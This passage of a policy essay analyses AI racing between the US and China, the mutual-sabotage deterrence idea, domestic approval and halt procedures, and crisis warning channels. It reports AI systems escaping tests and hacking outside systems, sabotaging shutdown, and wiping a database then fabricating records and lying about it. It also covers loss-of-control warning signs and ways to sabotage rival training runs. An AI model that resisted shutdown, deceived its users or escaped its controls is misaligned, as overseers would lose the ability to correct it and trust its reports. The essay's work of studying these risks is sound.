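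Rendall and colleagues reply that people trying to predict whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas trying to predict how humans could defeat them. They also point out that even an unfounded fear of a disarming attack could make a state quick to shoot in a crisis.

### The best reply from those who favour racing

The strongest argument for racing is that the rival may be racing already. If so, a careful state that holds back doesn't prevent the dangerous AI from being built, and it makes a less careful rival more likely to build it. Rendall and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they warn that states willing to ignore safety may reach superintelligence first.

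Some invented numbers show what the disagreement turns on. Suppose that an AI built by the careful country has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, or 20% if the country hurries. For its rival, the figures are 30% and 40%. A country that hurries alone comes first 80% of the time, and otherwise the two have equal chances. The overall chance of catastrophe is then:

| | Rival doesn't hurry | Rival hurries |
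|---|---|---|
| Careful country doesn't hurry | 20% | 34% |
| Careful country hurries | 22% | 30% |

A careful country that wanted only to avoid a catastrophe would hurry if its rival was hurrying, and not otherwise. But this conclusion is sensitive to the assumed risk. If hurrying raised the careful country's own risk to 30% instead of 20%, it would do better not to hurry, whatever its rival did.

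Rendall and colleagues fear that an American race would set off a Chinese one. In the table, an American decision to hurry would then raise the risk from 20% to 30%, not to 22%. Aschenbrenner's advice makes more sense if China will race whatever the United States does. Neither side of this argument can prove its view of China's intentions, so a government that decides to race is betting that China will race anyway, and its decision could help cause China to do so.

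Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, defends speed for a different reason. She argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, a faster and more open race would shorten that period, and AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival would read their actions.

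This argument is mainly about war and does less to answer the worry about control. Kreps says that the sooner armed forces test such systems, the sooner they can plan for known faults. But she assumes that governments and companies can observe much of each other's progress, and she concedes that a state might gain by hiding its own progress while its rival was open. A race gives states more reason to hide their progress. If it sped up development without making it more open, governments would be just as uncertain and testers would have less time.

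### Threatening to sabotage the rival

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject an American bid for monopoly because they expect China to stop it. They argue that if the United States controlled a superintelligence, China would be at its mercy, and if the United States lost control of one, China would be in danger along with everyone else. China would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the United States would do the same to a Chinese one. If both governments understood this, neither would attempt a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

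They describe a ladder of increasingly serious actions:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages, break into employees' phones and learn where the important work happens.
2. Hackers or bribed insiders secretly spoil the training of a model, for example by corrupting its data or weights, or by making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer may not suspect sabotage.
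3. Open cyberattacks delete code or disable a data centre's cooling or power supply.
4. Missiles or bombs hit data centres or the power plants that serve them.
5. The attacker threatens or strikes targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think states are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still get in. They want governments to make the standoff safer by telling each other what the steps are, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. They also want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited defences against nuclear missiles.

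Danzig's point that deterrence can't prevent accidents applies only partly here. MAIM couldn't deter a malfunction, but it might deter the rushing that makes one more likely. *Against racing to AGI* adds that mutual deterrence would slow both countries down. But MAIM concerns bids for superintelligence. A state is unlikely to bomb a data centre to stop a rival from fielding an ordinary cyber agent, so MAIM wouldn't prevent the accident in the opening case.

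### Objections to MAIM and the replies

One of the usual conditions for deterrence is a red line that both sides understand. Nuclear deterrence has a clear one. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that a state knows what it is responding to when a nuclear attack happens. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that focuses on the danger of superintelligence, tested the mutual sabotage proposal against the usual conditions and concluded that it didn't yet meet them.

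The most natural red line would be AI that carries out AI research without human help, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider the most likely way to lose control. But this automation is gradual. If, as one critic complains, Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI development tasks, it isn't obvious whether China should act at 50%, 90% or 100%, or how it would know the figure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

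Hendrycks and colleagues answer that a state can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so it doesn't have to rely on spies. Inspections would help, but the plan would then need the rival's cooperation, which it had seemed not to require.

A second objection, made by Mazarr of RAND, is that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that it wouldn't have to, because most computing power for AI is in large data centres and a cyberattack could spoil a single training run without touching the others. Their answer is fairly convincing as long as the most advanced models need enormous data centres. But Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would leave no obvious target.

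The most serious objection is escalation. Under mutual assured destruction, each side can retaliate even after a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* expresses this with a simple formula. If we ignore the cost of the attack itself, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(1 − p) × D ÷ p,

where p is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons and D is the damage from retaliation. If p is 10%, the prize has to be more than nine times as large as the damage. At 90%, a ninth of the damage is enough. Secure weapons keep p low, so attacking first makes no sense.

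In the model, nobody can retaliate against a state that has won the race to an aligned AGI, so a rival has to act before the race is over. MAIM therefore encourages states to act early, unlike nuclear deterrence, which encourages them to wait. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues had earlier warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". If Fearon is right that states could still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a rival has AGI, a state can wait, but it also has much less reason to threaten sabotage.

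Hendrycks and colleagues reply that missile strikes will probably be unnecessary, because cyberattacks can serve the same purpose and leave few signs. But a cyberattack can't deter a state that never notices it, and may provoke retaliation if the state does. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI made data centres very hard to hack or infiltrate, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

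A government also might not carry out such a threat. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not do it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, though they think this could change if a rival's AI was visibly improving itself very quickly.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance. On this view, governments will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is more useful to ask how to make the threats less dangerous. This is a good reason to discuss escalation in advance, but a weaker reason to build up the means of sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend.

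Secret sabotage could itself cause an accidental release. Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a model, spread far beyond the plant it was meant to damage, and an AI agent sent to disrupt a training run might do the same. Sabotage that corrupts a model's data or weights might also leave the model slightly worse but still usable, with faults that its owner's tests don't find. A government in a hurry could then deploy it, and the attacker would have made its rival's AI harder to control without delaying it much.

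### Riding it out

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to quickly counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. The goal is to avoid a strategic disaster however AI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible for afterwards. The strategy does not depend on winning the race, slowing it or sabotaging a rival.

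Mazarr's version, "Resilient Equilibrium", includes more reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would keep investing enough to avoid falling far behind, watch foreign AI closely and protect its infrastructure. It would also train people to keep essential services running in a reduced form during a disruption.

Resilience is attractive for preventing accidental releases mainly because a country that expects to survive second place has less reason to cut its precautions. In the race models, this means a smaller winner's advantage. Resilience also limits the harm from an accident wherever it starts. A power company that can disconnect its control systems and keep operating is better protected against an escaped AI agent, whether Chinese or American, and against ordinary criminals. *Winning the AI Pentathlon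 Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as part of competing well, which may appeal more to a government that dislikes talk of slowing down.

Protection is expensive, though. Mueller notes that a state pays for most defences in advance, that they can slow its own AI work, and that an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. Defences would also undermine MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable, so a government can't fully pursue both strategies. If it protected its data centres while its rival believed in MAIM, the rival might conclude that it was preparing to seek dominance.

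*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous review, makes a similar point about how Beijing might interpret the rideout strategy. It also argues that resilience won't be enough if AI improves itself very quickly, because a country could survive the transition and still be hopelessly behind. Mazarr expects superintelligence to come from "a thousand incremental steps" and to arrive unevenly, which would give countries time to adapt. That is plausible for weapons, factories and medicine, where new ideas need trials and production, but less reassuring for cyber agents, because the length of the software tasks that AI can complete is doubling every few months.

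Frelinger and Mueller's strategy could reduce the pressure to hurry without requiring anyone to trust China. Unlike a race or a campaign of sabotage, it would still be useful if the fears about superintelligence turned out to be wrong. But it would reduce the pressure only if officials believed that the country could cope with coming second. An agency with an untested AI agent and a worrying intelligence report might still deploy the agent, however well protected the country's power stations were.

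## What can a government do within its own borders?

The director in the opening case could deploy an untested agent because nobody else had to agree. A government can change this without its rival's help by deciding in advance who must approve an AI, what evidence they need and who can order a halt. It can also prepare for those precautions to fail. The United States took several new measures in 2026, but nearly all of them concern companies rather than the state's own programmes.

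| American measure | Does it bind companies? | Does it bind the state's own programmes? |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Indirectly, as suppliers | Yes, but not for cyber agents |
| June 2026 order on early access to models | No, the reviews are voluntary | Not through the reviews |
| Export controls on models | Yes | No |
| White House accord | Only "morally" | No |
| Training pauses | Only the company that chose to pause | No |
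| Evaluators inside companies | Only by agreement | No |

### Approval for autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main American rule on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before it is fielded. The under secretary for research must also approve it the first time, and the under secretary for acquisition the second. If the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets later change beyond what was originally approved, it must go through both reviews again.

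The weapon also has to pass realistic tests against an enemy that adapts. If it can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask for more instructions, and operators need clear procedures for switching it off. These are good tests of controllability, although a misaligned system could still pass them. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the previous version didn't either.

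Some weapons don't need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend a base against sudden attacks, which presumably includes Patriot, even though it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Officials can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized, and officials who think they are in a race will see many needs as urgent.

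It is unclear whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, and in 2023 the site still couldn't determine whether any had. If none had, either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had granted waivers.

The biggest gap for accidental releases is that the directive excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". It also excludes systems that aren't weapons. The Army could therefore field the self-copying agents it wants from ECHOTRIBBLE without these approvals, and a ministry could do the same with an AI that runs its logistics. The department's 2020 ethical principles call for the ability to deactivate an AI that behaves in unintended ways, but they don't name an official who must confirm that ability exists before an agent goes into service.

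The directive took effect in January 2023 and can run for up to ten years, according to Human Rights Watch. It apparently still applied in July 2026, when Tan called for updating its definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). But it is a department policy, not a law, so the Barrier Removal Board that Hegseth ordered in January may be able to waive it. The under secretary for research, who is responsible for setting up that board, is therefore supposed to both stop unready weapons and remove whatever delays weapons.

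A modest reform would be to require two senior approvals for any cyber agent that can copy itself or act outside its owner's network. Routine defensive agents could stay exempt so that reviewers aren't overwhelmed.

### What Washington asks of AI companies

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that invites companies to let the government review their most capable models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) contrasts it with President Biden's 2023 order, which required companies to report safety tests of any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including tests of whether the model could replicate itself. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Within a week of signing the new order, he also directed the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, *Trump orders military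 to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the voluntary system soon became less voluntary. The order provides for government access up to 30 days before release and disclaims any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The article argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

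Washington can stop a release, but companies can't plan for its review without knowing the criteria. The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to share information about the framework in early November. A review before release also comes too late to prevent an escape during development, like the one at OpenAI.

Early access could be more useful to the government's own testers. If military testers also had a model for the 30 days before release, they would have up to 60 days to test it without any change to the Pentagon's 30-day deadline.

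The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 deals more directly with loss of control. Leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it after several companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.
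2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The voluntary White House AI safety accord states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International 2026). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord may not change much at first, because the signatories already followed several of its practices (Deutscher 2026, *Prominent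 tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*).

The fourth layer is probably the most valuable. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Executives would find it harder to dismiss a warning that also went straight to a committee of directors, provided the directors were willing to delay a product.

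The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law, and some members of Congress are already interested. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) mentions a bipartisan draft bill that appeared in the same week as the June order. A law could also require the layers for government programmes, with an official outside the programme replacing the board committee.

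### Pauses and outside evaluators

Companies did more in late 2026 than the accord called for. OpenAI stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Unlike the cyber agency in the opening case, OpenAI also requires a model to pass a review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

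Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Smaller experiments continue during the delay, and competitors can keep working. The six weeks could still be very useful if Anthropic spends them fixing its security, since those fixes don't depend on when the next model arrives.

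Each company can end its own pause at any time. A pause also does not affect models a government has already bought, and an agency that wants a newer one can buy it from another supplier.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside the company. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic says six METR staff now have employee-like access and compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

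Evaluators working inside a company can read records that the company wouldn't think to send them, which matters because Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering transcripts for METR. But these evaluators need the company's invitation, and nothing suggests that they can keep examining a model once it moves to a classified network. There, a government would need inspectors who have security clearances and don't report to the programme's director.

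### If the government ran the project itself

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the United States could reduce the risks if it brought the development of artificial general intelligence under direct state control. She takes no position on whether it should. One advantage is that domestic companies would no longer compete by cutting precautions, and in the race models, risk is usually lower with fewer teams. But the foreign rival would remain, and a secret state project might alarm it more than several companies do.

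The plan centres on a separate safety authority, a civilian-led board of technical experts. Congress would give it the legal power to approve or block major decisions. The board would review a model before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal deployment, and whenever someone wanted to give the model more access or computing power. At each point, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed, so a director couldn't deploy the model alone.

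Stopping training would be much easier than starting it. Any member of the technical staff could ask for an immediate halt, and one designated colleague would carry it out. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Whoever asked might have to justify the halt in writing within an hour, and longer halts would need approval from more senior people, up to the board. The president could also order a halt.

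If staff can halt the project themselves, a spy or a disgruntled employee could delay it by inventing a danger. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that requiring senior approval to continue a halt beyond an hour would limit the damage. A less drastic version would let staff only request a halt, but the AI might escape before anyone read the request.

Warnings would also need to reach leaders quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a channel modeled on CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other leaders. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she recommends a procedure like that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in which a three-person panel hears an employee's technical objection. Someone else can present the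 objection to keep the employee anonymous, and the employee can appeal. Either channel might have carried the early warnings at OpenAI to its leaders.

To protect the weights, the project would keep its data centres off outside networks and prepare a plan in case of theft. But this isolation also rules out a remote off switch, so even a shutdown order from the president would have to go through the designated person on site.

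Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for models much more advanced than today's. If the board kept to its rules, it would therefore have to stop the project at some point, perhaps for a long time. The pressure to lower its standards would be greatest when intelligence suggested that the rival was close. Legal independence and fixed terms would help the members resist, but a president and Congress determined to win could still change the law.

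### The nuclear standard: always and never

Nuclear weapons designers call their version of this problem surety. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never explode otherwise. Since 1968, American designers have had to keep the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire or plane crash.

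Engineers can't demonstrate such numbers by testing. To be 95% confident of the second one, they would have to put weapons through about three million accidents without an explosion, so they rely on design instead. A "strong link" blocks the firing circuit until it receives a unique signal that an accident is very unlikely to imitate. A "weak link" is a part the weapon needs to detonate, and it breaks early in a fire, before the strong link can fail. Coded locks, and a rule that nobody may be alone with a weapon, guard against deliberate misuse.

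A government could build a weak link, a part designed to disable a system when something goes wrong, into the program that runs a cyber agent. Nobody can build one into the AI model itself, because nobody knows which of its weights would make it disobey. The program could require a new code every 24 hours, issued by two people together, and delete the agent if no code arrived. This would fail if the agent learned to change the program or run without it, so the program would need protection from the agent as well as from enemies.

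An agent that needs codes to keep running would be less dependable in war, because an enemy could disable it by blocking the codes. Armed forces have resisted trading reliability for safety before. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the codes on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that the locks wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied it. For most cyber agents, preventing an escape should take priority over reliability, because a country can usually do without one agent for a day but can't recall one that has spread.

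### China's rules

China's main AI rules are stricter than the American ones, but they also apply mostly to companies. Since August 2023, firms that offer generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities if the AI could influence public opinion. The rules don't cover organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, so they don't apply to internal deployment or a military laboratory's own work.

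Other Chinese documents address the control problem more directly. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee revised in September 2025, discusses loss of control, but it is guidance, not law. China's 2025 national emergency plan also mentions AI safety. Neither shows what a PLA unit must do before it gives an agent access to a network.

China has published no known equivalent of Directive 3000.09. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, it called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, act without any human control, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A weapon apparently must have all five features to be unacceptable, so one that nobody could stop might be acceptable if it could tell soldiers from civilians. The PLA may have stricter internal rules, but outsiders can't check.

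### Noticing that control has been lost

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues, found that governments were poorly prepared for losing control of an AI. They had no agreed way to recognise loss of control and no clear threshold for treating an incident as an emergency. Early warning depended mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring. Ordinary defences such as firewalls might not contain an AI, particularly if it had gained control of many computers before anyone noticed.

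Somani and colleagues want governments to agree on a definition, protect whistleblowers, track large amounts of computing power and consider requiring developers to report incidents. They also want developers to practise their emergency procedures regularly. Events in the summer of 2026 support their position on thresholds, because OpenAI didn't treat the first signs in May as an emergency.

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has tried to supply the missing thresholds. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, borrow a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack. Analysts first list what they would expect to see, then watch for it. The list for AI has seven signs:

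- *Scheming:* the AI pursues goals of its own while appearing obedient.
- *Manipulation:* it exploits vulnerable users or its own operators.
- *Deception:* it gives people false beliefs, by lying or by leaving things out.
- *Self-preservation:* it resists shutdown, correction or replacement.
- *Unauthorised resource acquisition:* it obtains access, permissions or outside help that nobody granted.
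- *Goal misgeneralisation:* it competently pursues the wrong goal in new conditions.
- *Drift:* its good behaviour wears away during use.

Researchers have seen all seven, at least in experiments. For example, the research group Palisade tested whether models would let their computer shut down in the middle of a task. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority made sabotage rarer but didn't eliminate it in every model.

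Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define six warning levels. At level 0 nobody has seen any of the signs, and at level 1 they appear only in research. Level 2 means isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 means a consistent pattern of them. Level 4 means widespread incidents, several signs in one case, deliberate concealment or measurable harm. At level 5 the means of control have failed and the harm is widespread.

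The levels are hard to apply. The coding AI that wiped a company's live database in 2025 also made up more than 4,000 user records to hide this, and falsely told its user that the data couldn't be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues regard this as deception, with some self-preservation. The case could count as level 4 because the AI did measurable harm and concealed it, or as level 2 because it was an isolated incident that people quickly contained. An official would need to know which features are enough by themselves to set the level. The researchers decline to say what level the world is at now, and they warn that by level 4 people may have too little time to contain the AI. A government should therefore decide what it will do at levels 2 and 3, when acting is still fairly easy.

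### The "Robot Insurgency" exercises

RAND tested how officials might handle a much worse case. In 2025 it ran a two-hour exercise, "Robot Insurgency", four times with different groups. Participants played members of the US National Security Council who had to advise the president, and a facilitator played the national security adviser.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators blame AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through computers around the world and have begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

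RAND reports that 50 people took part. Seventeen were current or former government officials, including seven who had held senior posts, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the same session.

The groups couldn't choose a response in the first turn without deciding who had attacked. If it was China, they saw an act of war and wanted to deter further moves, for example around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They thought these responses were incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. But they found some steps that made sense in every case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

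Even after identifying the attacker in the second turn, participants didn't know which systems they could shut down or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They wanted to strike back at the agents but weren't sure how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that people would wreck equipment the country needed.

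These results show what informed people felt they lacked, but they don't predict what a real government would do. RAND built a loss of control into the scenario, so the exercise isn't evidence that one is likely. It also put participants in the position of the victim, so it didn't test whether a government that had released the agents itself would admit it.

### Why shutdown is costly

Switching off an AI is easy while it runs in one data centre. Once it has spread, the machines it runs on are also doing useful work, and the authorities have to decide which ones to turn off.

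Suppose an agent has infected 1,000 of a country's million most important computers. A scan detects 99% of infections and wrongly flags 1% of clean machines. It finds 990 infected computers but also flags 9,990 clean ones, so if the authorities switch off every flagged machine, about ten of every 11 will be clean. The scan also misses ten infected machines. If the agent doubles its copies every day, those ten become more than 1,000 within a week, and the authorities have to start again.

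Turning everything off would avoid the need to choose, but it would do enormous harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, less than 1% of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The cause and the repair were known in that case, whereas people restarting their machines after an AI attack couldn't be sure that the AI had gone.

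RAND's participants also noticed practical obstacles. Private companies own most of the machines, and many of the robots come from abroad. A software off switch may fail if the AI has already taken over the software, so some participants wanted physical switches. One group pointed out that the AI might also have compromised the telephone and computer networks that officials would use to organise a shutdown. The cheapest preparation is probably to practise running essential services in a reduced form, as Mazarr recommends.

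### Why attribution is hard

Investigators usually trace a cyberattack through the computers it came from, the tools used and the target. A runaway agent can make all three misleading. It may attack from machines it has taken over in other countries and use tools that anyone can download. Its targets may make no sense as part of any government's plan. Even identifying the model isn't enough to establish who was running it, since many groups can run a model with published or stolen weights.

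They also have to find out whether anyone intended the attack. An agent that exceeded its orders may leave the same traces as one that followed them. The best evidence is in the owner's records, but the people running a secret programme may not share them. Agents that erase themselves, as the Army wants from ECHOTRIBBLE, would leave even their owner with little evidence.

A government can at least prepare to find out quickly whether a runaway agent is its own. An office outside the programmes could keep a secret register of every agent that can act on outside networks, with a copy of its software and a record of where it has permission to go. Investigators could then check an unknown agent against the register within hours. The register would be a valuable target for spies, and it would fail if the most secret programmes could opt out. But if the agents in RAND's exercise had been American,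 the president might have learned this from the register before any forces moved towards Taiwan.

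## How could rival states warn and help each other?

When a government discovers that a runaway agent is its own, it has to decide whether to tell the country the agent is attacking. If it says nothing, that country may take the accident for an act of war. Hotlines and promises to report accidents reduce this danger without requiring anyone to slow AI development. Diplomats use the term "confidence-building measures" for such steps, which lower the chance of an accident or a misreading without limiting arms. A government can go further and teach its rival how to keep AI under control.

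### How an accident could pass for an attack

An AI model has already entered a foreign government's computers by accident. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia, an American ally, could accept this explanation. Chinese officials who found an American model in their health ministry's computers would be more likely to suspect spying.

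Suppose the cyber agent in the opening case is American, and it has copied itself into the computers of China's railways during a US naval exercise near Taiwan. Trains stop in two coastal provinces. Chinese investigators find American hacking tools, and since the army moves its troops by rail, the generals advise Beijing to assume an attack is coming. China puts missile units on alert. Most American commanders have never heard of the agent, so they see China mobilising for no apparent reason and send reinforcements. The agency's director could explain what happened, but only by admitting the accident and exposing secret tools. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) adds that AI can speed up this kind of escalation and give leaders more information than they can absorb.

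With a warning channel, a duty officer in Washington could call a counterpart in Beijing as soon as the agency noticed the escape. The officer would say that the agent is American and that nobody sent it to China, and would explain how to recognise and block it. Chinese engineers could check part of this within minutes by trying the blocking method. Washington could also postpone the naval exercise, which it would be unlikely to do if it were about to attack. Beijing would still be angry, but it would have a reason to wait before responding.

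A warning has to be believable, because an attacker could claim that its attack was an accident. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20% chance that an intrusion by an American AI is accidental. It expects the United States to report 70% of real accidents and to disguise 10% of deliberate attacks as accidents. A warning then raises Beijing's estimate to 64% (0.14 ÷ 0.22). If Beijing instead expects the United States to disguise half of its deliberate attacks, the warning raises the estimate to only 26%. Details that Beijing can check would therefore persuade it more than assurances would.

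In the first version of this example, the probability that the attack was an accident falls from 20% to 8% if the victim receives no warning. So once a channel exists, a government that hasn't noticed its own agent's escape looks guiltier than it would without the channel. A government could easily be slow to notice, since OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to notice its own agents' attack. The victim should therefore also be able to use the channel to ask whether an agent belongs to the other side.

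### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. It was the first such statement by the two countries, but it doesn't cover the cyber agents or warning systems that could frighten a leader into using those weapons.

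Talks resumed under President Trump. He and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Leaving them out probably helped, since neither country had to give up anything in the race to accept the proposal.

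Xi then visited Washington, and each government published its own list of results. The Chinese list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), says the two sides will set up an AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House used almost the same words, but wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI" (ChinaTechNews (2026), in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, quotes both texts). It also said the two sides had agreed to use the new name (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list doesn't use it.

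According to China's list, the two militaries will also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because military officers would have to interpret an alert during a crisis.

Bessent went further in a speech on November 10, saying he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary didn't mention either subject.

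Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about AI's security risks and make sure that AI always stays under human control. It presents this as Xi's view, not as a joint commitment. Trump spoke of guardrails but gave no details, and told the same gathering that the United States opposed global AI regulation (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

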